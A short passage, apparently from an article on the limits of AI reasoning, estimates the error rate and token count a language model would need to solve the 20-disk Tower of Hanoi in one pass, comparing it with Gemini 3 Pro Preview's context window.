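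To have an even chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle in a single pass, a model would need to make fewer than about one error in 1.5 million moves. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the list of moves would also take about 10 million tokens, ten times the context window of Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Even a perfectly accurate model would therefore have to divide the work among several calls, unless it could write a program instead.
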